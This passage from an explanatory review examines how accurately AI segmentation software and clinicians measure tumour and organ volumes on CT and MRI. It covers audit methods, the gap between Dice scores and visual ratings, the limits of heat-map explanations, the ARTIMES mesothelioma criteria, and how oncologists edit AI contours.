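LungDoc found the most nodules but had an average volume error of 29%. The Siemens program missed nearly a third of the nodules but measured those it found about as well as the radiologists did. A department can't assume that a program that finds nodules well also measures them well.

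The two least accurate programs did especially badly on part-solid nodules, which have a dense core inside a hazy rim. Their average errors on these nodules were 55% and 44%. They also did badly on nodules of 15 to 20 mm, even though large nodules should be easier to measure, probably because all the part-solid nodules were 15 or 20 mm across.

A lower radiation dose makes images grainier, and the radiologists' average error on CT slices rose from 13% at the standard dose to 19% at the lowest. Over the same reduction in dose, the error of the program InferRead fell from 37% to 29%. So a radiologist can't tell from how clear an image looks how accurate a program's volume will be.

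The comparison probably favours the radiologists. They recorded diameters, so their volumes presumably came from a formula, and such formulas work well for smooth spheres like the artificial nodules. The test was also easier for the software than real scans would be, because the nodules sat between blood vessels without touching them. *Reproducibility of Volumetric Computed Tomography of Stable Small Pulmonary Nodules* excluded nodules that touched a vessel or the lining of the lung because its software could not measure them reliably.

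Chen and colleagues report average absolute errors, which treat a volume 30% too large the same as one 30% too small. Readers therefore can't tell from these averages whether a program always overestimates volume or sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates it. A constant 30% overestimate would mostly cancel when the follow-up scan is compared with the first, but errors that vary in direction would not. Chen and colleagues recommend using the same program at screening and follow-up, which helps only with errors that stay the same.

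### Overlap and volume in thymic tumours

Thymic epithelial tumours are much harder to measure than smooth spheres. These rare tumours start in the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, and often spread in curved layers along the pleura, the lining around the lungs. A straight line across such a layer may pass through healthy lung. In earlier work, researchers at the US National Cancer Institute found that measuring volume revealed progression an average of 72 days sooner than RECIST, but took a lot of time.

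The same group then trained a neural network to do the contouring. *Physician-guided deep learning model for assessing thymic epithelial tumor volume* (Choradia, Lay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a doctor draws a box around each tumour and the network labels the tumour voxels inside it. Trained annotators outlined the tumours by hand to create the reference standard, and oncologists and then radiologists reviewed the outlines.

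On 61 test scans from 20 patients, the average Dice score per scan was 0.77. The volumes differed from the reference by an average of 16.1 cm³, or 22%.

A Dice score can't be converted into a volume error. Suppose the score for one scan is 0.77. The network's mask might have exactly the right volume but lie partly in the wrong place. If the mask lies entirely inside the true tumour, its volume is 37% too small. If it contains the whole tumour and extends beyond it, its volume is 60% too large.

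Percentage errors can mislead too. For tumours in the mediastinum, the central part of the chest, Choradia and colleagues report an average absolute error of 11 cm³ but an average relative error of 526 times the reference volume. A few extreme cases must have produced this average, most likely ones where the network marked a large region that overlapped a very small reference tumour. Dividing by such a small volume gives an enormous ratio. The median error and a list of the worst cases would be more useful than the average for judging individual tumours.

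The results also depend on the doctor's box. For hospitals whose image viewers can't accept boxes, the researchers tried a coarser method in which the doctor picks cells from a grid laid over the lungs. With the grid, the average Dice score fell to 0.59 and the average volume error rose to 46.3 cm³. If the tumour has grown beyond the box by a follow-up scan, the network measures only the part inside, and the contour may fit that part perfectly. In one scan, the network marked fluid as tumour, and the Dice score was 0.55.

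The system usually returns a volume within 10 minutes, but the researchers did not formally time it or test whether radiologists using it measured tumours more accurately.

### What clinicians say about volumes

In *Clinician Perspectives of a Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based 3D Volumetric Analysis Tool*, Desroches, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked specialists about tumour volumes in NF2-related schwannomatosis. People with this inherited condition develop benign tumours on the nerves for hearing and balance. As the tumours grow, they can take the shape of an ice cream cone, with a round body and a tail, and one or two diameters describe that shape poorly.

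Fourteen clinicians rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). They agreed strongly that two clinicians could measure different sizes on the same scan (mean 4.64) and that volumes would help set clearer thresholds for growth (4.50). They tended to disagree that linear measurements are sensitive to small changes in diameter (2.43).

The researchers also interviewed 12 clinicians, who were more cautious. They knew from experience what a change in diameter meant for a patient but had no such experience with volumes. They also worried that there was no gold standard for checking volumes. Linear measurements have no gold standard either, as Desroches and colleagues point out, but clinicians are used to them.

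The study is small, and the researchers are developing their own volume tool, which they described when they invited people to take part. It is reasonable evidence of what these specialists want, but it can't show that volumes would improve their decisions. The specialists' worry about a gold standard is well founded, because a volume is usually checked against another person's contour, and Desroches and colleagues note that tracing one of these tumours by hand can take hours.

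### A full audit of a volume

The checker first confirms that the software used the right images, then compares the slice thickness, reconstruction kernel, contrast timing and software version with those of the earlier scan. Multiplying the voxel count by the voxel volume and comparing the result with the reported volume takes a few seconds and rules out an arithmetic error.

The checker then scrolls through every slice, turning the overlay on and off to see the edge underneath the contour. Next, the checker looks at the coronal and sagittal planes, which show the body from the front and the side. A contour that looks smooth on each axial slice may jump sideways from one slice to the next, and these views show the jump as a step. Thick slices also produce regular steps, which are not in themselves a contouring mistake.

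The top and bottom of the structure need particular care because the partial volume effect makes the structure fade gradually there, so it is hard to tell which slice is the last to contain it. If a 30 mm sphere fills six 5 mm slices, leaving out one end slice loses about 7% of the volume.

A mask can also include pieces separate from the main structure. Software can list them by size, a method called connected components analysis. Chupetlovska and colleagues note that a few stray pixels barely affect the volume, and that software can remove them automatically by deleting every piece below a chosen size. But this could also delete a small tumour deposit, so the checker should look at the pieces before removing them.

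Finally, the checker puts the new contour beside the old one. If the volume has risen by 30%, the images should show that the structure has grown, either in one place or by a thin layer all the way round. If the only difference is that this year's contour includes a vessel, the checker can correct it and recalculate. The clinicians in Desroches and colleagues' survey wanted software that overlays successive scans for this purpose.

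This audit can still miss a contour that is slightly too far out everywhere, because an error of half a millimetre looks fine on every slice. Clinicians can test for this by hiding the overlay, tracing the structure by hand on two or three slices and comparing the areas. An error of half a millimetre all round makes a 10 mm nodule measure 11 mm across, which makes the area on its middle slice 21% too large. Small differences between tracings are normal, but if the software's area is larger every time, the software is probably placing the edge further out than the clinician does.

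### Checking only some of the slices

A busy checker may be tempted to look at a sample of slices. Suppose a mask covers 300 slices and is wrong on 15 of them. The chance that ten slices chosen at random will all be good is

(285/300) × (284/299) × … × (276/291) ≈ 0.59

So this check misses every error about 59% of the time. With 20 random slices, the chance is still 35%.

Segmentation errors often affect neighbouring slices, because those slices look alike. If the 15 bad slices are next to each other, a check of every 15th slice will always include one of them, wherever the checker starts. This also takes 20 slices. Shorter runs can be missed, and a run of seven bad slices has only a 7 in 15 chance (47%) of including one that the checker looks at. If the errors are scattered at random, regular spacing works no better than random sampling.

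Even then, the checker has to recognise the error on the slice. The coronal and sagittal planes can help because a single sagittal image crosses all 300 slices. If the slices are 1 mm apart, contour errors on 15 consecutive slices could appear as a 15 mm bulge or notch in the outline, as long as the image passes through the errors.

The table compares the work of checking a diameter with that of checking a volume.

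| | Two-dimensional measurement | Full-volume measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Time to repeat | Seconds to redraw a line on a saved slice; longer to search for the largest slice again | Seconds to recalculate from the mask; minutes to hours to trace the structure again by hand |
| What the department must save | The slice, the two endpoints and the identity of the lesion | The mask, the exact images, the voxel spacing, the scan and reconstruction settings, the software version and any edits |
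| Errors that are easy to miss | A good line on the wrong slice; a different lesion from last time; a change in the patient's angle | An edge slightly too far in or out everywhere; missing end slices; stray pieces; a change of settings or software between scans |
| Fit to irregular shapes | Poor: one line can miss growth in other directions | Good: the mask can follow any shape, but small edge errors have a large effect on thin structures |

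## What can a look at an AI overlay miss?

A full audit takes time, so in everyday work clinicians usually check an AI contour by eye. Looking at the overlay and the number beside it catches many of the most dangerous errors, but with some errors both look normal.

### What a quick look catches

Clinicians know anatomy well, so they notice an outline on the wrong organ almost at once. If the software labels the spleen as the left kidney, the shape and position are wrong on slice after slice. A gross leak, such as a liver contour that extends into the heart, is just as obvious. Clinicians can also spot an absurd measurement at a glance, such as a prostate volume of 2,000 mL, which is larger than most livers.

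Reviewers can even catch failures by eye that an overlap score misses. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026) tested RatoGuide, a program that contours organs for radiotherapy, on 69 patients, deliberately including difficult cases such as patients with a collapsed lung or an artificial hip. Two radiation oncologists and two medical physicists scored every contour by eye. A contour failed if at least two of the four judged that it needed complete redrawing or that the software had not recognised the organ. Four of the 35 heart contours failed, all in patients with difficult anatomy. Yet every heart contour had a Dice overlap score above 0.8, which researchers generally count as good agreement.

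### Errors that leave nothing odd to see

A look at an AI overlay can miss contour errors narrower than a pixel. A contour half a millimetre too far out can add a third to the volume of a 10 mm nodule, and the display makes such a shift even harder to see. Many image viewers smooth the pixels when the radiologist zooms in, so the edge on the screen looks more exact than the data behind it. The contour line also covers part of the edge it should follow. Turning the overlay off uncovers the edge but doesn't make the image sharper.

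A contour can also look right on every slice where it appears and still be incomplete. In some of Tozuka and colleagues' patients, the outline of the oesophagus (the food pipe) stopped abruptly partway along. If an oesophagus of even width runs through 100 slices, each 2 mm thick, and the contour ends 20 slices early, the Dice score is still 2 × 80 / (80 + 100), or 0.89, although 4 cm of the organ is missing. The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (HD95) shows the gap much more clearly. A computer measures the distance from each point on the reference outline to the nearest point on the software's outline, then does the same in reverse. For each direction, it finds the distance that 95% of the points stay within, and the HD95 is the larger of the two. In this example it is 30 mm.

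A small piece of an organ that the software leaves unmarked can matter more than a large one, depending on where it is. Radiotherapy plans limit the dose to healthy organs, measured in gray (Gy). One limit at Tozuka and colleagues' hospital is that the 2% of the rectum receiving the highest dose must receive less than 61 Gy. In one patient, the software left out the part of the rectum next to the treatment target. The dose calculated from the software's contour was 4.25 Gy too low, so a plan that broke the limit appeared to meet it. The paper does not report how the four reviewers scored that contour.

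If the software omits 3 mL beside the target from a 60 mL rectum, the Dice score is still 0.97. But the 2% of the rectum that receives the highest dose is only 1.2 mL, so all of it could lie in the missing piece. A checker who looks only at whether the drawn line follows the rectal wall may not look beyond that line.

The contour may also be perfect while the label or unit is wrong. If the report template swaps the left and right kidneys, nothing on the image looks wrong. Unit errors in volumes are easy to accept because a sphere with ten times the volume is only 2.15 times as wide. A tumour of 0.9 mL is about 12 mm across, and one of 9 mL is about 26 mm across. Both are ordinary sizes for a tumour, so the checker will catch a misplaced decimal point only by comparing the reported volume with the size on the image. The rating studies described below asked reviewers about contours, so they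 don't measure how often labels and units are wrong.

Finally, the image may not show where the edge of a tumour or organ is. After brain surgery, the margin of a remaining tumour can merge with swelling and scar tissue on MRI, and specialists draw it in different places. The edge of the prostate is also hard to see on CT at its lower tip and near the seminal vesicles, where the neighbouring tissues look much alike. Looking harder doesn't help in these cases, so the checker needs an agreed convention or a different kind of scan, though some software can mark where its own contour is uncertain.

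### Visual ratings against geometric scores

In Tozuka and colleagues' study, visual ratings of contours often disagreed with geometric scores, and in both directions. This suggests that the two don't both measure the quality of a contour.

| Structure | Contours with a Dice score above 0.8 | Contours that failed the visual review |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 100% | 11% |
| Aorta | 86% | 31% |
| Spinal canal | 43% | 0% |
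| Prostate | 41% | 0% |
| Oesophagus | 15% | 26% |
| Superior vena cava | 9% | 6% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the reviewers were judging how easily they could fix a contour. A score of 3 out of 5 counted as a pass, even though it meant the contour needed revision before clinical use. The reviewers passed some oesophagus contours that stopped too early, because adding a few missing outlines is quick. A ragged edge on slice after slice takes much longer to repair, so a contour with that problem could fail even with a high Dice score.

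The visual review is a sensible way to rate a first draft, but a contour that passes isn't necessarily safe to use unedited. The researchers applied the radiation doses that patients had received to both the manual and the AI contours. In five patients, the bladder dose stayed within a limit according to the manual contour but exceeded it according to the AI contour. Only one of those five AI bladder contours had failed the visual review. For the prostate, which is the target of the beam, the researchers say clinicians should correct every slice, however good the contour looks.

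The study covers one program at one hospital, and two of the researchers own shares in the company that makes the program. The study also has no second set of manual contours, so nobody can tell how many of the low Dice scores reflect ordinary disagreement between people.

In *Comparison between artificial intelligence-based and manual organ delineations* (Polymeri, Johnsson and colleagues, 2026), three radiation oncologists from different hospitals rated both 120 AI contours of the prostate, bladder and rectum and 120 manual contours of the same organs. They saw the contours separately and in random order, without being told whether a person or the AI had drawn them. The four-point rating scale ran from usable without changes to fit only for deletion.

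The oncologists rated the manual contours higher. They wanted no changes or only minor ones in 53% of their ratings of AI prostate contours, compared with 69% for manual ones. For the bladder the figures were 78% and 88%, and for the rectum 68% and 83%. But they still wanted major changes or a complete redraw in 31% of their ratings of manual prostate contours, even though all the manual contours had already passed a quality check.

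The ratings of the AI contours showed no correlation with their Dice scores for any of the three organs. One likely reason is that the oncologists applied different standards. Their ratings varied substantially, even though they had held three meetings to agree on the scale and practised on ten cases per organ. Each Dice score also depends on a single manual contour, which another specialist might have drawn differently. The scores covered a fairly narrow range, with no bladder or rectum contours below 0.7, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The result is good evidence that a Dice score can't predict what a particular clinician will accept, but it doesn't show whether the score or the clinician's judgement better reflects the patient's anatomy.

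### Can clinicians tell AI contours from human ones?

Researchers sometimes test software by asking whether experts can tell its contours from a person's. In *AUGMENT*, a 2024 preprint, McCague, Buddenkotte and colleagues showed 20 people 80 CT scans of ovarian cancer, half contoured by software and half by a radiologist. The participants ranged from medical students to consultants who specialise in this part of the body. On average, the students answered correctly 62% of the time and the specialists 67%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

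The participants also rated the quality of each contour. They gave AI contours higher scores when they thought a person had drawn them, and human contours lower scores when they thought the software had drawn them. Beliefs about a contour's origin can therefore affect its rating, and they could have affected Polymeri and colleagues' results too, because their oncologists noticed possible signs of AI, such as angular outlines and stray marks outside the organ.

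In a smaller test by Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), reported in *Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling*, a radiologist with 15 years of experience with trauma scans did no better than chance. The radiologist looked at 18 contours of internal bleeding and misjudged the source of 12. With so few contours, someone guessing would get at least 12 wrong about one time in eight. In one patient, the human expert had left out some of the blood along the side wall of the pelvis, and the radiologist mistook this for a machine error.

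A contour that looks as if a person drew it can still be wrong, because people make mistakes too. Software trained on human contours can learn the habits of the people who drew them. If those people always ended the rectum contour too low, the software will probably do the same, and its contours will look normal to any reviewer with the same habit.

On a difficult task, human contours can contain many errors, so matching them can be a low standard for AI. In a separate part of McCague and colleagues' study, an expert radiologist scored contours of 27 scans from 0 to 7, where 7 meant no visible errors. Contours by trainee radiologists averaged 3.22, and the AI contours did not differ significantly from them.

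Conversely, a contour that looks artificial may be accurate. Dreizin and colleagues show three earlier scans in which an expert made a mistake, such as missing a little blood or including some bladder wall, and the software got the same area right. A reviewer who treated an artificial look as a sign of error might have made those contours worse.

### Estimating a volume by eye

When a clinician looks at a number and judges it about right, they are comparing it with their own rough estimate. Schiller, Pristoupil and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative estimation of pleural effusion volume on chest radiography*, measured how accurate such estimates are for pleural fluid, which collects between the lung and the chest wall. Two radiologists, with 19 and 9 years of experience, estimated the volume on each side of the chest from the X-rays of 88 patients. Each patient also had a CT scan on the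 same day, and a radiology resident traced the fluid on the CT to provide the reference volume.

The two radiologists' estimates were off by an average of 300 mL and 250 mL, when the median volume where there was fluid was only 389 mL. Both tended to overestimate. Their confidence in an estimate had no significant relationship with its error, so feeling sure gives a radiologist little reason to trust an estimate, at least on this task.

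The two radiologists' estimates agreed more closely with each other (intraclass correlation 0.88) than with the CT volumes (0.64 and 0.74). A second opinion by eye could therefore make a wrong estimate seem more reliable than it is.

The study also tested ChatGPT 5.2, a general-purpose AI model, which had an average error of 264 mL. A radiologist who checked its figure by looking at the same X-ray would be comparing it with their own estimate, which is about as inaccurate. They would need an ultrasound or CT scan for a more accurate check.

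Volume is hard to judge from a chest X-ray, because the image flattens the whole chest into one picture. A contour on a CT scan gives the checker much more to look at, and estimates made with it may well be better. Schiller and colleagues' results show how poorly people can judge a volume without measuring it, but don't include an error rate for checking overlays.

### When a rough look is enough

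Clinicians often need to know only whether a volume is above or below a threshold, and a rough look at the overlay may be enough if the volume is far from the threshold.

In Schiller and colleagues' study, the second radiologist's errors did not grow or shrink with the amount of fluid. About 95% of this radiologist's estimates fell between 457 mL below the CT volume and 749 mL above it. Suppose doctors investigate further when there is at least 300 mL of fluid, and this radiologist estimates 1,500 mL. The true volume is probably between 751 mL and 1,957 mL, so the decision is the same anywhere in that range. If the estimate is 500 mL, the true volume could be anything from zero to 957 mL, so the estimate gives little indication of whether it reaches 300 mL.

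The radiologists sorted the fluid collections fairly well. With the best cut-off for each reader, 79% and 83% of the chest sides fell in the correct group, above or below 300 mL. But those cut-offs were 227 mL for one radiologist and 513 mL for the other, so "about 300 mL" meant different things to them. The researchers also chose and tested the cut-offs on the same patients, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would be elsewhere.

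A rough check is reasonable when even a large error wouldn't change the decision, but this has to be true for every later use of the number. A volume of 1,500 mL may be good enough for deciding to investigate today. But if it goes into the report, another doctor may compare it with next month's volume to judge whether treatment is working. An error of 300 mL that didn't matter for the first decision could then look like an improvement.

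### What a heat map computes

When the software reports a finding, such as "pneumothorax, 94%", clinicians may be tempted to use its heat map to check it.

Grad-CAM is one of the most common ways to make such a map. The last layers of an image network hold a stack of coarse grids, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for pneumothorax would change if the values in a grid rose slightly, and averages this over the grid to get a weight. It then adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values:

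map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

Here each A is a grid and each w is its weight. The software stretches the result over the original image and colours it. In one common network design, the grid has 7 by 7 cells. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell is 5 cm wide, however smooth the colours look.

This coarseness matters because networks can learn shortcuts. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) describes pneumothorax models that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model can do well in tests and then miss a new, untreated pneumothorax, which is when the finding matters most. If the drain lies 2 cm from the trapped air, a coarse map may cover both. A radiologist who sees colour over the air may reasonably conclude that the model detected it, even though the score came from the drain.

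Durak and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which match what a clinician would expect, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model actually computed. A clinician can judge plausibility by looking, but testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model. In one such experiment, Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced a network's learned values with random ones. Several widely used explanation methods still produced similar maps, which suggests that those maps mostly traced edges and textures in the image.

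Clinicians have more reason to doubt an AI finding when the heat map highlights an odd place than to trust it when the map highlights a sensible one. Even then, the error may be in the map rather than the finding. Durak and colleagues cite a mammography study in which the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the marked lesion only 41% of the time. For two related methods, the figures were 30% and 35%.

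Written explanations have the same weakness. A language model can produce a fluent, plausible account of why an image shows cancer, but the account may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

### Do explanations help readers catch errors?

Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. 88% agreed that AI should explain its diagnosis, and the physicians preferred a box on the image combined with a written report. But half of them trusted false AI diagnoses across the types of explanation tested.

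Heat maps seem to have little effect on accuracy. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the heat map, 31% were changed to a wrong answer.

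*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps. The maps were also better placed than those in the mammography study, with the brightest point inside the lesion 91% of the time. However, the radiologists always read the images first without the maps and then with them, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. A fair test would have given half of the images a second reading without maps.

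Clinicians' ability to catch the AI's errors matters more, and the evidence on this is discouraging. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when the AI was systematically biased and came with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

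Poor explanations can make clinicians distrust a model. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of AI for a group of muscle diseases, seven radiologists complained that the heat maps were too broad and often highlighted the wrong place. Five of them said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust. Distrust is safer than trusting a misleading map, but it doesn't tell the radiologist which of the model's answers are right.

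Experience may offer some protection against automation bias. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues in which a language model's explanations increased this bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But clinicians may not notice how an explanation affects them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate, and more willing to follow the AI, when the explanation pointed to features of the image in front of them than when it compared the image with typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence.

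## Do clinicians find and correct errors in AI contours and volumes?

ARTIMES is an AI system that measures the volume of pleural mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. Its developers, at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, say that people can't realistically measure these tumours in full but can easily check the AI's measurements. If that is true, a clinician's review is a strong safeguard for AI volumes. The study that set out the ARTIMES criteria, published in *The Lancet Oncology* in June 2026, mainly tested whether the volumes are useful, so most of the evidence on checking comes from studies of other parts of the body.

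### Why mesothelioma needs a volume

Mesothelioma grows around the lung like a rind. Under the usual response criteria, modified RECIST, the reader measures the tumour's thickness at two places on each of three slices. As Chen, Helm and colleagues (2016) point out in *Computer-aided volumetric assessment of malignant pleural mesothelioma on CT*, this measures the tumour at only six points, whatever its shape. If the tumour spreads sideways to cover twice the area without getting thicker, its volume doubles, but all six measurements can stay the same. The reader also has to find the same six places on the next scan.

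*Development and validation of artificial intelligence-assisted volumetric response criteria in pleural mesothelioma* describes how the developers replaced these six lines with a volume. They trained a neural network on 1,176 CT scans annotated by 12 radiologists and a pulmonologist, and on 100 scans without tumour. The study used 10,926 scans from 2,080 patients in total.

The developers also had to decide how large a change in volume should count as progression or response. For progression, they looked at how tumours grow without treatment, using 611 scans from patients who had not yet started therapy or who received only supportive care after it. For response, they used the variation between readers on 451 scans. *New AI criteria boost accuracy of mesothelioma staging* (Allan, 2026) reports that the smallest detectable change was 35 mL and 12.4%, and a smaller change could be a difference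 between readers.

Under the resulting criteria, a tumour has progressed if it has grown by more than 40% and more than 35 mL from its smallest volume, or by more than 70 mL whatever the percentage. A new lesion outside the pleura also counts as progression. A tumour whose smallest volume was 50 mL has to exceed 85 mL, a rise of 70%, because a 40% rise would be only 20 mL. At 100 mL the limit is 140 mL, and at 300 mL it is 370 mL, a rise of 23%.

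The rule for partial response is less clear. Allan defines it as a fall of more than 35 mL or 15% from the largest volume, or a fall of at least 75%. If either 35 mL or 15% were enough, the 75% rule would be redundant, so the criteria probably require both. The 75% rule would then cover small tumours, such as one that shrinks from 40 mL to 10 mL.

The developers tested the ARTIMES criteria on 4,674 scans from 943 patients in eight clinical trials. ARTIMES and modified RECIST detected progression in almost the same number of patients (635 and 629), but ARTIMES detected it sooner, at a median of 124 days compared with 162. ARTIMES also ranked patients by survival more accurately. Its concordance index, roughly the share of patient pairs in which a method correctly predicts who will die first, was 0.83, compared with 0.73 for modified RECIST and 0.5 for guessing.

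In a comparison of eight whole trials, progression-free survival explained 88% of the variation in overall survival when the developers measured progression with ARTIMES, but only 6% when they used modified RECIST. Eight trials are very few for this kind of analysis. The 95% confidence intervals are 42% to 100% for ARTIMES and 0% to 97% for modified RECIST, so the true difference could be much smaller.

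### Did anyone test whether checking is simple?

Sjaak Burgers, a pulmonologist on the project, says that deciding whether each pixel is tumour is difficult and time-consuming, according to the version of the institute's announcement in Technology Networks, *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Assessing Mesothelioma Treatment Response*. He adds, "Checking whether the AI model has done it correctly, however, is simple."

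The Netherlands Cancer Institute, the only hospital currently allowed to use the model on patients, says that a physician always reviews the measurements. It doesn't say whether the physician looks at every slice, how long the review takes or how often it changes the volume. In an editorial that Allan describes, Kevin Blyth, a respiratory physician, suggested using the system in clinical trials, where the radiologist doing the independent central review would see the AI's volumes as a first read and correct them where necessary. This would be quick, but the radiologist would not be re-measuring the volumes independently.

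The survival results are good evidence that the volumes contain useful information about patients, but we can't tell much from them about how well clinicians checked the contours, because volumes can predict survival well even when the contours are wrong. For example, if the software overestimated every tumour's volume by 20%, the patients would still be in the same order by tumour volume, so the predicted ranking of their survival would not change.

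In the study, the software's contours had a Dice score of 0.94 to 0.95 in internal testing, but only 0.71 to 0.80 against contours that people had drawn by hand. The hand-drawn sets were small, with 37 scans in total. Another external set, of 101 scans, used contours that radiologists had corrected rather than drawn from scratch. If a radiologist starts from the software's own contour, any error they overlook becomes part of the reference standard and is scored as correct.

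The developers also measured the share of the tumour's surface that lay within 3 mm of the reference surface. It was 98% in internal testing and 81% to 93% against the manual contours. However, 3 mm is a generous margin for a thin tumour, since an error of 0.5 mm on each face adds 20% to the volume of a sheet 5 mm thick.

An error of about that size can change the response category. A 300 mL tumour that is 5 mm thick everywhere covers 600 cm². If the contour is accurate on one scan but 0.6 mm too far out on each face on the next, the measured volume rises by 72 mL, enough to count as progression. The limit of 35 mL suggests that readers rarely differ this much, but it can't rule out an error that they all share.

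None of these comparisons measured how many of the software's mistakes a reviewing physician finds. The closest planned test is the COMET trial, which the same institute registered in January 2024. In the design described in ISRCTN's *Tumor volume measurements vs diameter-based measurements (mRECIST) for response evaluation* (2024), three radiologists assess every scan with both ARTIMES and modified RECIST, in random order and at least four weeks apart. Without the gap, a radiologist who had just recorded progression with one method might add extra volume to get the same answer with the other. The target was 52 patients.

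COMET mainly tests whether the three radiologists agree with each other at least as well when they use ARTIMES. The trial also records how many minutes each method takes and compares the AI's contour with the reviewers' final one. The times would help show whether checking is quick, and the comparison would show how much the radiologists change. Neither would show whether their changes are correct, because the registered design includes no separate contour drawn without the AI. ISRCTN lists the trial as completed, with an end date of December 2025, but as of February 2026 it listed no results.

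### Drawing a mesothelioma by hand

The first half of Burgers' claim is well supported. Chen, Helm and colleagues studied 45 scans from 15 patients and found that a radiologist needed a median of 68 minutes to contour the tumour on one scan by hand. At that rate, contouring the 4,674 scans from the eight ARTIMES trials would take about 5,300 hours, or more than two and a half years of 40-hour weeks. With the older semi-automatic program they tested, the radiologist spent 2.8 minutes marking points inside the tumour, and the computer then ran for about 23 minutes.

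Readers can measure tumour volume more quickly without AI by outlining the tumour on only some slices. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Frauenfelder and colleagues, in which readers outlined every fourth or fifth slice and a computer filled in the rest. The readers agreed much better on these volumes than on modified RECIST, with a kappa of 0.9 compared with 0.33. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. So some of the advantage of volumes comes from measuring the whole tumour rather than from AI.

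The second half of the claim, that checking is simple, is harder to accept for mesothelioma. On CT, the tumour is nearly as bright as the surrounding tissue, and many patients also have fluid around the lung or a partly collapsed lung. To check a contour, the physician has to decide whether a grey area is tumour, fluid or lung, the same decision that makes drawing the contour difficult.

Experts often contour the same tumour differently. *New Updates of the Imaging Role in Diagnosis, Staging, and Response Treatment* (Romei, Fanni and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Pavic and colleagues in which three experienced radiation oncologists contoured the same mesotheliomas, and the median Dice score between them was just 0.26. It also describes a study by Gudmundsson and colleagues in which neural networks wrongly labelled large collections of fluid as tumour. Gudmundsson's group later found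 that human observers also disagreed more when there was fluid on the scan.

Contours can rarely be compared with the tumour itself, but Armato and colleagues compared volumes from hand-drawn CT contours with the volumes of tissue that surgeons then removed. The correlation was 0.66 overall and 0.18 among the smaller tumours. The removed tissue also included some that wasn't tumour, which may make the contours look less accurate than they are.

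A physician reviewing an ARTIMES overlay, or any other overlay, would probably notice a large error but not an edge that is off by half a millimetre. Checking for small errors, or checking anywhere tumour meets collapsed lung, may not be much easier than drawing the contour by hand.

### When two oncologists edit the same contour

The most detailed evidence on how clinicians handle AI contours comes from prostate radiotherapy. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two radiation oncologists, each with more than ten years of experience, contoured the prostate and nearby organs of 15 patients by hand. Two months later, they edited contours that a commercial program, Limbus, had drawn for the same patients.

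Each oncologist did each task twice, at least two weeks apart. The researchers told them they were contouring 30 patients, when there were only 15, so that they would not look for repeats. Afterwards, a panel of one radiologist and two prostate specialists agreed on a contour for each patient. The researchers added ten more patients for the comparison with these consensus contours, for a total of 25.

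| Dice score | Prostate (target) | Rectum | Bladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two oncologists, drawing by hand | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Between the two oncologists, editing AI contours | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Unedited AI against the consensus | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| First oncologist against the consensus, by hand | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| First oncologist against the consensus, edited AI | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
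| Second oncologist against the consensus, by hand | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Second oncologist against the consensus, edited AI | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The oncologists found and corrected errors. For the prostate, the first oncologist's edits raised the AI's average score from 0.74 to 0.81, and the second's raised it to 0.80. But both oncologists had scored higher when they drew the prostate by hand, and their edits closed only about two thirds of the gap between the AI's score and their manual scores. The remaining differences are small but statistically significant.

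The largest edge errors improved least with editing. The HD95, the distance that 95% of edge errors fall within, averaged 9.7 mm for the unedited prostate contours and 11.8 mm after the second oncologist's edits. It was 5.4 mm when the same oncologist drew by hand.

Editing worked well for organs with clear edges. The edited bladder contours were at least as close to the consensus as the manual ones, and the edited contours of the femoral heads (the rounded tops of the thigh bones) mostly were too. A department could therefore reasonably trust edited contours for some organs and be more careful with others from the same program.

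The study had only two oncologists, and they always drew contours by hand first and edited the AI contours second. It is unclear whether they were also the two prostate specialists on the panel. If they were, the consensus would tend to resemble their manual contours, which would make the edited ones look worse by comparison.

### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

The two oncologists agreed much more closely with each other when they edited, even though their prostate contours moved further from the consensus. This can happen because they both started from the same contour.

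Suppose the true edge of the prostate is at 0 mm. Drawing by hand, one oncologist puts it at +1 mm and the other at −1 mm, so they differ by 2 mm. When they instead edit a software contour with the edge at +3 mm, the first moves it back to +2 mm and the second to +1.5 mm, and each thinks the result looks right. They now differ by 0.5 mm, but both are further from the true edge than when they drew it by hand.

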